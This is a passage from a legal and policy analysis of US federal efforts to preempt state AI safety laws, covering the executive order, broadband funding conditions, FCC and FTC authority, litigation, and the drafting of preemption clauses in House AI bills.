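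| Commerce notice tying broadband money to AI laws | March 11, 2026 | No guidance on these funds by Sept. 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1; still a proposal in mid-October |
| Federal Communications Commission proceeding on AI disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | Waiting on the list in April |
| Proposal for a preemptive federal law | No date | White House framework of March 20 |

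S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) reported the January memo. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported the three missed deadlines in April and observed that agencies were trying, on a tight timetable, to write novel policies that would survive in court.

The Commerce list matters most for the catastrophic-risk laws. At a minimum, it must name state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and those that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. SB 53 and its successors are more exposed to the second test than to the first, because they consist largely of compelled disclosure and do not regulate model outputs. The order also directs White House advisers not to propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centers or the state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposal for Congress, and nothing in the order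 stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

### Withholding money

The order's main financial threat is to withhold money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion for high-speed internet. About $21 billion remained after states planned their construction projects, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. States expected to spend part of it on job training, telehealth and technical help for rural businesses. The order would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this non-construction money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

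Federal law may not allow much pressure on states through grant conditions. Congress holds the spending power, and in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court let it attach conditions to grants if the conditions are clear, relate to the purpose of the money and do not coerce the states. The Court upheld a threat to withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) it rejected a threat to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funding, which came to more than 10 percent of the average state's budget.

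States would struggle to show that the threat to their broadband funding amounts to compulsion. New Hampshire has nearly $200 million at stake, but the money is a one-time grant. Their better argument is that Congress never made AI policy a condition of the program, and officials cannot add major conditions that the statute does not authorize. States could also object that the condition is unrelated to the program's purpose. In response to that objection, the order requires the Commerce notice to explain how differing state AI rules threaten broadband projects. The connection is weak, because an installer can lay fiber in California whether or not an AI developer there publishes a safety plan.

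California is already in a similar dispute about telecommunications rules. Advocacy groups urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion in federal BEAD money because they feared its conditions would displace state regulations. The state took the money but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules and the rules obliging a carrier to serve everyone in its area (Neenan 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). Two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan 2026) reported that the agency running the program had not changed its position.

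Unlike preemption, a funding condition lets a state keep its law by turning down the money. The order also directs agencies to consider requiring states with existing conflicting laws to sign a binding agreement not to enforce them while they receive a grant. Such an agreement would bind only the states that signed it.

The federal government cannot order states to cooperate, so it has to bargain with them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) it held that Congress could not forbid state legislatures to legalize sports betting. This rule against commandeering binds the president as well as Congress. A federal AI law could therefore invite state attorneys general to enforce it but could not require them to, and it could not make California's Office of Emergency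 Services process incident reports for a federal agency.

### Persuading legislators

The administration's most effective step against a frontier safety bill so far was a message with no legal force. On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill closely resembled SB 53, with the same computing threshold and 15-day deadline for incident reports, and it also required child-protection plans for popular chatbots.

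A House committee unanimously supported the bill, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. Either way, the letter probably contributed to the bill's failure. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

This kind of pressure depends on party loyalty. Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the Illinois act in July, almost five months after the Utah letter. In June, six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were regulating it more. By July, legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills that year, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

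### The Federal Communications Commission

Federal agencies can preempt state law, but only with power Congress has given them. A valid federal regulation displaces conflicting state rules much as a statute does. An agency that has no authority to regulate a subject cannot stop states from regulating it.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether state AI rules interfere with the agency's duties. FCC chairman Brendan Carr cited section 253 of the Communications Act, which he said lets the FCC step in when states block "modern infrastructure". The section is narrower, barring state and local rules that prevent anyone from providing a "telecommunications service" and requiring the FCC to preempt them.

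*Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, explains why section 253 does not cover AI. A telecommunications service, such as a telephone network, carries the user's information from one place to another, whereas a chatbot generates information. Even broadband no longer counts as a telecommunications service, because the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it is an "information service", a category over which the FCC has little direct power. AI models reach their users over broadband, so they are even further from what section 253 covers. The FCC sometimes claims "ancillary" authority over matters closely connected to its main duties, but courts have refused to extend that authority to what happens before or after a transmission.

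Some supporters of preemption also doubt this route. In *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?*, Spiwak argues for a single national framework but concludes that the FCC is highly unlikely to succeed. Spiwak also warns that stretching the Communications Act to cover AI could greatly expand the FCC's powers, which is an odd result for a deregulatory administration to seek.

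The FCC has lost a similar case before. In 2018 it gave up most of its authority over broadband and, in the same order, tried to bar states from adopting their own net neutrality rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court threw out that bar because the FCC had given up the authority it needed to impose it. California's net neutrality law then survived a separate challenge. Likewise, a federal preference for light AI regulation does not displace state laws unless Congress enacts it.

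The Communications Act also contains two models for a Congress that wants an agency involved. Under section 253, state rules stand until the FCC finds that a particular rule blocks market entry. Under section 332, Congress itself barred states from regulating mobile phone rates and let them petition the FCC to get that power back. If Congress followed the section 253 model for AI, a developer would have to keep following a state law until it won its case at the agency. Under the section 332 model, the state law would stay blocked until the state persuaded the agency to restore it.

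The executive order also directs the FCC, once Commerce publishes its list, to consider whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. That would put the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act at issue, but the FCC would need the same missing authority. The FCC's recent work on section 253 concerns cables. Carr's June 2026 proposal would set a 120-day limit for reviewing wireline permits and cap local fees, according to *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr's Latest Reckless Proposal to Strip Local Authority* (Scarato, 2026), a newsletter by an opponent. Its summary lists no state AI laws among the proposal's targets.

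### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a better claim to jurisdiction, since it polices deception by almost any business, including AI companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that would apply the section to AI. The FTC (2026) reasons that users expect objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward ideological goals deceives them. It argues that a state law compelling such steering conflicts with section 5 and is "impliedly preempted", and gives Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination as an example.

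Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports two facts that weaken this argument. Colorado had already repealed the provision, and the FTC did not respond when asked whether any current state or city law violates federal law.

The theory also depends on secrecy. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the policy's target as outputs distorted toward undisclosed objectives. A company that told users it adjusts its model to comply with a state discrimination law would not seem to be deceiving anyone. It could probably obey both the state law and the federal ban on deception, even under the Supreme Court's broad view of impossibility.

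Finally, a policy statement only announces how an agency intends to enforce the law and lacks the force of a regulation. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's declaration, in the preamble to a rule, that its drug labeling decisions preempted state lawsuits. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in comments to the FTC that section 5 cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate violates the First Amendment.

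Tyler Thompson, a Denver lawyer quoted by Westword, thought the bigger news in the statement was that a company might face a deception claim for how it tunes a model. That threat might make companies wary of adjusting their models to suit a state, even if no court ever found a state law preempted. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC still listed the statement as proposed in mid-October, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). Even a final version would barely affect the three frontier laws, which do not require developers to change what their models say.

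### The courts

Courts need a legal ground to strike down a state law, and without a federal AI statute, state AI laws have little to conflict with. The administration's first lawsuit therefore relied on the Constitution. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over the 2024 act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own complaint in the case, *xAI v. Weiser*, on April 24 (Gibson, 2026). The department alleged that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. xAI and the department also raised free-speech claims.

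No judge has ruled on any of this. Colorado's legislators were already considering replacing the act, and all three parties asked the court to pause the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. On April 27 the court approved an agreed order that bars the state attorney general from starting enforcement or an investigation until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers the replacement law.

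Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement on May 14. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what Colorado dropped: the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the risk-management programs, the annual impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Businesses must instead notify people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as a job or loan decision. They must also explain an unfavorable result within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable.

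It is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed to this. Colorado had postponed the act before anyone sued, and businesses had lobbied against it for two years, but the suit probably added urgency. The new law removes the duty that the Justice Department attacked, so the department may need new arguments if the case continues. Colorado adopted its final regulations in late November 2026, which gives xAI 28 days to seek an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the attorney general may be unable to enforce it until well after that.

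xAI did worse in Minnesota, where it challenged a ban on technology that generates fake nude images of people. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. On September 4 a federal judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The claims there also rest on free speech.

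The executive order gives another ground, that some states "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". This argument draws on the dormant Commerce Clause. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts infer some limits on the states even where Congress has not acted. The doctrine mainly forbids states to favor their own businesses over those from other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), pork producers challenged a California law that bans the sale of meat from pigs raised in cruel confinement. California imports nearly all its pork, so the law's costs fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court still upheld the dismissal of the suit, and rejected the argument that a law is invalid merely because it has large practical effects in other states.

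The frontier laws look safer than the pork law under this test. Several of the largest developers are based in California, so SB 53 hardly protects local companies from outsiders. But a majority of the justices in *Ross* kept an older balancing test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. A challenger would have to prove a heavy burden, but developers' own lawyers expect only modest changes to existing compliance programs. A challenge would be stronger against a state law that dictated how companies train models anywhere in the country, with no link to sales or use in the state. *Ross* concerned a rule on goods sold inside California and did not settle how far a state may regulate conduct entirely outside its borders.

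The First Amendment is the more serious threat to disclosure laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and similar content. Companies could make a similar argument against publishing risk assessments, though describing safety procedures is less politically contentious than defining hate speech. Supporters of federal preemption have reason to be wary of a ruling in the companies' favor, because a federal statute requiring the same disclosures would face the same objection. Unlike preemption, such a ruling could leave neither the states nor the federal government able to require the reports.

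### Federal controls without preemption

While trying to limit state regulation, the administration has added controls of its own. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described these controls as a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

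On September 29, six frontier developers signed a White House accord that calls for internal safety controls, dedicated safety teams, board oversight and independent outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026). In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and it has since added a deadline for audits.

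None of these measures displaces the state laws. An export control is binding federal law and would override a state rule that contradicted it, but a duty to publish a safety framework does not contradict a ban on exporting a model. The accord is voluntary, so it preempts nothing, and a company could keep its promise of outside evaluation and still need the audit Illinois requires. Developers must therefore meet federal demands on top of the state ones. This gives a company that wants one set of rules a reason to seek a federal statute, since informal federal controls can change without a vote and provide no defense against a state attorney general.

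### Congress

Few lawyers doubt that Congress can preempt state AI laws under its power over interstate commerce, but finding the votes is difficult. In May 2025, the House passed the ten-year moratorium 215 to 214 as part of a large budget reconciliation bill. Republicans chose that type of bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most other bills need 60 votes to end debate.

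In reconciliation, the Senate's Byrd rule lets members strike any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. A plain ban on state AI laws was vulnerable to this rule, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, rewrote it as a condition on federal broadband money. The rule also makes it hard to include a federal safety standard, which has little to do with the budget. Reconciliation, the route that needs the fewest votes, therefore tends to produce a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them.

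Even that failed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that the moratorium would block state protections for children and musicians. At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some of those laws, but Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it on July 1, 2025. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted to strike it once it was clear that they had lost. House Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and gave up in early December. Trump signed the executive order days later.

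In June 2026 the White House and members of Congress discussed limiting state AI laws in exchange for support on child online safety, but they had not agreed on any text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). That month 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the House discussion draft.

With 56 seats in the new Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60 for a bill that lets stronger state laws stand, and then Trump's signature. A Republican bill that displaced state laws outright would need at least 16 Democratic votes. Democrats could try reconciliation, but it is as poorly suited to a safety law as it was to the moratorium. A statute that preempts state AI laws in 2027 will therefore need support from both parties, which puts supporters of federal safety rules in a strong bargaining position.

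*Murphy*, the sports-betting case, also affects how drafters should write a preemption clause. The Court held that a valid clause must regulate private parties, not the states. The Airline Deregulation Act passes this test even though its text is addressed to the states, because the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to set rates and routes free of state rules. Courts could read an AI moratorium the same way, but drafters can avoid relying on that by stating that a developer covered by the federal act has no duty to comply with specified kinds of state requirements. This wording gives developers a right rather than ordering state legislatures to act or refrain from acting.

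## Which state laws fall: drafting the scope

An express preemption clause describes the state laws it displaces using a connecting phrase such as "relating to" or "regulating", a subject such as AI systems or the development of AI models, and a list of exceptions. Since May 2025 the House and the White House have produced four such descriptions for AI. The first would have preempted a state law that makes chatbots safer for children. The same law would survive under the fourth, and might or might not survive under the second and third.

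### The four texts

The House moratorium of May 2025 would have barred states from enforcing laws "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The last term covered ordinary scoring software as well as chatbots. The main exception was for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) concluded that the House and Senate versions would both have blocked design, documentation and performance requirements for frontier models, along with a much wider range of rules on algorithms. Under the House text, states could still have passed AI laws, but could not have enforced them until the ten years ended.

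The White House framework of March 20, 2026, is four pages long and contains no statutory text. It recommends that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, a critical commentary, describes the more specific recommendations. States could not regulate AI development, penalize developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. They would keep generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers.

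The third text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026. For three years, Section 121 would bar states from establishing, enforcing or keeping in effect any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development means what a developer does before making a model available, such as choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety thresholds for release. The ban would not apply to generally applicable laws, common-law remedies, or laws on activities "upon or after" deployment.

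Seven weeks later the same two members introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as H.R. 9925, with two co-sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction on July 23 and its referral to two committees. Section 9(b) drops the word "development" and bars states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. Section 9(c) protects general laws that do not target AI developers, rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

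### What the House bills would put in place

The moratorium contained no federal safety rules, and Just Security found that the White House framework would impose obligations on developers only for child safety. The two House bills would replace the state catastrophic-risk laws with federal ones.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
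| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers, to federal minimum requirements |
| Report with each new model | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue | All frontier developers |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Check that a company follows its framework | Licensed auditor, twice a year, large developers | Independent auditor, every year, large developers |
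| Check that its safeguards are adequate | Same auditor | Licensed auditor, at least every six months, developers with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation per day | Same; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |

Parts of this are stricter than state law. Unlike the three state acts, both House bills would require a report of stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The main state fines also aren't multiplied by the number of days a violation lasts.

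The larger change is that licensed outside auditors, which the bills call independent verification organizations, would judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels" of mitigation. The bills define this as enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. No state act contains a comparable standard.

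Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that states could not easily copy this system. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, whereas the June draft would let the Commerce Department set the "minimum quality" of published documents. Bullock also expects the Illinois audits to become less rigorous. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete by being lenient, and the Illinois act does not explicitly authorize rules to prevent this. Under the House bills, developers would still choose their auditors, but Commerce could revoke an auditor's license if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

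Bullock found it unclear what would happen under the June draft's federal audit if the auditor judged a company's safeguards inadequate. The July bill now requires the developer to answer the auditor's recommendations in writing within 14 days, and the auditor to say within another seven whether the answer is adequate. The developer must then include the auditor's opinion in a report to Commerce. The department must also write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill's list of finable violations does not include ignoring a recommendation.

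The emergency order is the last resort. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, and after that for renewable 90-day periods on a written finding. Willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. An emergency order would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, though the administration could cite other grounds for a restriction. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credits the bill for this power but objects that the company that wants to sell a dangerous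 model would still make the initial decision to release it.

Both bills also displace state law outside their preemption sections. A licensed auditor would be immune from federal and state claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is a federal suit for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. According to Bullock, only the threat of being sued would discourage companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors under the Illinois act. A legislator who read only the preemption sections would miss that the bills largely remove this threat for licensed auditors.

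### How courts read the wording

"Relating to" is among the broadest phrases a preemption clause can use to define its scope. The Airline Deregulation Act preempts state laws "relating to" an airline's rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the act barred state attorneys general from using general consumer-protection statutes against misleading fare advertisements. The Court read the phrase to cover any state action that has a connection with, or reference to, airline rates, and it rejected the argument that the act displaced only laws written specifically for airlines. It left room for state actions whose effect on fares is too remote to trigger preemption, but the case shows that a broad phrase can displace general laws unless the statute protects them.

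The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, on unwanted commercial email, is much narrower. It displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate the use of email to send commercial messages, but not laws that are not specific to email, such as contract and trespass law. A court can start by checking whether the text of the state law regulates commercial email. The act's exception for state laws against falsity and deception caused more trouble. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006), a federal appeals court widened the preemption by reading the exception narrowly, holding that it did not save an Oklahoma claim over immaterial errors in an email.

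*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned indirect regulation. A federal clause barred states from adding to federal requirements for slaughterhouse operations. California had forbidden slaughterhouses to process animals that could not walk, or to sell their meat. The state argued that the sales ban regulated sales, not operations. The Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" and that otherwise a state could impose any operating rule by banning the sale of meat produced in some other way. The pork producers in *Ross*, the 2023 case on pig confinement, lost partly because they had no such federal clause to rely on.

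Bullock applies these cases to the June draft. "Specifically regulating" has never appeared in a preemption statute, so no court has interpreted it. He places it between "relating to" and "expressly regulates" in breadth, and predicts a functional test like the one in *National Meat*. Under that test, a state law would be preempted if it worked mainly as a rule about development, or if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops models, even if the state had written it as a rule about deployment.

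That prediction is reasonable but uncertain. It relies on statutes with broader wording, as Bullock acknowledges, and the June draft expressly protects laws on activities upon or after deployment. A judge could conclude that Congress chose to allow some indirect influence on development. The moratorium used the word "regulating" without any such protection, so a functional test would have been easier to defend under that text.

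The White House's phrase "undue burdens" would be the hardest of these to apply. Just Security traces it to the balancing test under the dormant Commerce Clause, but the framework counts burdens on AI instead of interstate commerce and ignores a law's local benefits. A law that saved many lives could therefore be preempted because it slowed the adoption of AI. A court would also need to know how much the law costs companies, and nobody has good evidence of that.

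Just Security also objects that "generally applicable" has no precedent in preemption statutes. That is slightly overstated, since the federal law on employee benefits has long spared "generally applicable" state criminal laws, and the email statute uses a similar idea. But the phrase leaves open how broadly a court should describe a law. Some states, for example, require employers to audit automated hiring tools for racial and gender bias. Under the White House wording, a company could argue that this requirement is preempted because it applies only to software, while the state could argue that it survives because it enforces a discrimination rule that applies to every employer.

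The word drafters choose for the displaced state rules can also affect whether injury suits survive. Under the federal boating statute in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), states may not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce a law or regulation" setting certain safety standards. The Supreme Court held that these words meant statutes and regulations, so a man could still sue an engine maker for negligence after a propeller killed his wife. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a statute displacing state "requirements" for medical devices did block injury suits. The June draft uses almost the same phrase as the boating statute. The July bill covers any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", which is closer to the medical-device wording.

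### Six state laws under the four texts

The table applies the four texts to six examples. California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans AI built or used for certain harmful purposes. The chatbot law is one like Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which applies to chatbot operators.

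| State law | Moratorium, May 2025 | White House, March 2026 | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Falls | Falls | Mostly falls; **uncertain** for duties at or after release | **Uncertain**: depends on "new" |
| RAISE Act | Falls | Falls | Mostly falls; **uncertain** for duties at or after release | **Uncertain**: depends on "new" |
| AB 2013 | Falls | Probably falls | Probably falls | Probably survives |
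| TRAIGA | Falls | **Uncertain** | Rules on development fall; rules on use survive | Survives |
| Chatbot child-safety law | Falls | **Uncertain** | **Uncertain** | Survives |
| Negligence claim | Probably survives | **Uncertain** if a third party misused the model | Survives | Probably survives |

The June draft would clearly remove some parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, such as the requirement that companies explain how they test a model before release. But the draft protects rules on activities "upon" deployment. California and New York could use that word to defend their transparency reports, and the rest of the exception to defend reports of later incidents. Even so, Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in the law firm DLA Piper's analysis *US Federal*, read the draft as a threat to all three frontier laws.

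AB 2013 raises the same question, because developers must publish their summaries by the time they offer a model to Californians. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt the law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and Bullock considers that almost certain. The July bill, however, would preempt a training disclosure requirement only if it relates to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 covers matters such as copyrighted and personal data, so it should survive.

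Preempting state rules on development but not on use would remove part of TRAIGA, which covers both. Among other things, the Texas law forbids developing a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, or one that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. The June draft would let Texas punish people who distribute or use such a system, but not those who build it, and it contains no matching federal ban. The White House text is unclear on this point because it would protect state child safety laws but also end state regulation of development.

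Lawyers disagree about whether companion-chatbot laws would survive the June draft. Samp and colleagues expect them to. Bullock thinks some might not, because operators may be able to satisfy them only through training or fine-tuning, which the draft counts as development. A company that must retrain its model to comply has a stronger claim that the law regulates development than one that can add an age check or a filter. Whether a law survives could therefore depend on engineering evidence, and could differ between companies or change as better filters appear. The July bill avoids the question by protecting laws on AI harms to minors whether they bind the operator or the developer.

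Negligence claims are the most likely to survive preemption because they exist independently of AI. The June draft explicitly protects common-law remedies. The July bill does not, and its phrase "other requirement" could in principle include a jury's finding that a developer should have acted differently. But negligence law does not target AI developers, so the first exception should cover it. The White House framework threatens these claims most because it would shield developers from penalties for a third party's unlawful conduct. If a scammer used a chatbot to defraud a retiree, the developer could argue that this shield covers a negligence suit as well as a state fine.

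### Existing laws or only later ones

Under the July clause, a state may not adopt or enforce any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" in the three subject areas. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so its obligations are not new in the ordinary sense. The drafting history supports that reading. Under the June draft, states could not "continue in effect" any forbidden law, a phrase that plainly covered existing laws. The July bill dropped it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, writes that the bill would take precedence over "new state laws".

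The sponsors appear to have used "new" to mean additional to the federal obligations, so a state law of any age is preempted if it demands more than the act does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at closely related state frontier-safety statutes and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples, all of which existed when the sponsors introduced the bill. This reading also fits the bill's purpose, since a federal standard that left the three state acts in place would give companies a fourth set of rules.

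Neither side has a decisive argument from the text. Because the act bans enforcing a forbidden law as well as adopting one, it seems to cover existing laws, but the enforcement ban could equally be meant only for laws that a state adopts later in defiance of the act. A summary from one member's office carries less weight than a committee report, and many judges give little weight to either when the words have an ordinary meaning. A court that still applies the presumption against preemption to express preemption clauses would resolve the doubt in the states' favor. Even if a state law survives the clause, a developer could argue separately that it conflicts with the act.

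The clause sets no date for deciding which laws are new. This leaves unclear whether it covers the Illinois audit duty, which became law in July 2026 but does not apply until January 2028, or new rules that New York's Department of Financial Services can write under an old statute. If the clause preempts only later laws, California, New York and Illinois would keep their laws but could not add to them, and the other 47 states could not copy them. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updated definitions, but the legislature might be unable to adopt any that covered more companies.

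Changing a few words would settle whether the clause covers existing state acts. To displace them, a drafter could delete "new" and refer to any obligation "whether adopted before or after the date of enactment". To protect them, the drafter could limit the clause to laws "adopted after" a stated date and specify how it treats amendments and agency rules. Trahan's revision of the bill since November would instead displace only less stringent state laws, so a state law's stringency relative to federal law would matter more than its age.

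### Matching preemption to the federal rules

Many critics of the June draft wanted federal law to displace state rules only on the subjects it regulates itself, and the July bill reflects that principle. Bullock calls this one-to-one preemption. He would accept losing the state rules on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reports in exchange for strong federal ones. Trahan gave a similar test in a June interview with Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, saying that preemption with no meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium".

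The principle protects the public from losing a safeguard without a replacement. It also lets legislators compare each displaced duty with its federal replacement. And it divided opponents of preemption, which helped the bill. Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause, according to *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office. King reports that Bullock, who had judged the June draft net-negative, called the new version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

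The June draft fails the test because it would remove AB 2013 and parts of TRAIGA without providing federal equivalents, and because its preemption clause covers any AI model while its safety duties apply only to frontier developers. Bullock thinks the larger loss would be the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become clearer and stricter rules become politically possible.

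The July bill comes closer, but its clause still covers more than its federal rules do. ARI warns that loose drafting could extend it to safety problems that affect patients and consumers. For example, the heading of the paragraph on incident reports refers to frontier AI, but the text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are linked to catastrophic risk. If a state required the developer of a diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, the developer could argue that the clause bars the state's rule. Yet the federal act would not require such a report, because a frontier developer reports only critical safety incidents, and most diagnostic models are not frontier models. Adding the words "catastrophic risk" to that paragraph would close most of this gap.

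A smaller mismatch concerns who has to comply. A company that had spent $10 billion on training but earned almost nothing would not count as a large developer, because the July bill requires both spending and revenue. It would have to give the government incident reports and a report on each model, but it would not need a framework or an audit. Once the clause applied, states could not require a framework or an audit either. King wants the top tier to cover any company that passes either threshold, and making the same change to the large tier would solve this problem too.

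Supporters of a single national standard, by contrast, worry that a narrow clause invites evasion. A state that may not require a safety report could require something else that has the same effect. *National Meat* gives courts a way to deal with crude attempts. If a state banned the sale of any model whose developer had not published an audit, a court could treat the sales ban as an audit rule and hold it preempted.

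The harder problem is a state law that goes beyond the three listed subjects. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Section 9(b) does not seem to cover such a ban, because the ban does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The July bill could therefore stop a state from asking for a safety plan while allowing it to prohibit the model outright. A developer would argue conflict preemption. It would say that Congress let companies weigh benefits against risks and gave Commerce the power to halt a model, and that a state ban interferes with that arrangement, much as a state duty to install airbags interfered with the federal choice in *Geier*. The state would reply that Congress listed the subjects it wanted to preempt and left this one out.

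Drafters should settle whether states can ban dangerous models rather than leave the question to a court. If Congress wants one authority to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, it can add release standards as a fourth preempted subject, since the act contains a matching federal standard and emergency power. If it wants states to step in when Commerce does nothing, it can list their power to ban dangerous models among the exceptions. To limit evasion more generally, the clause could cover any state requirement "of the type" that named sections of the act impose, wording Congress used for food labels. Courts could then look at what a state rule makes companies do, and the federal duties would still limit how far the clause extends.

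Some evasion is also acceptable, because Congress can later preempt a state law that gets around a narrow clause, as it did with Vermont's food-labeling law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

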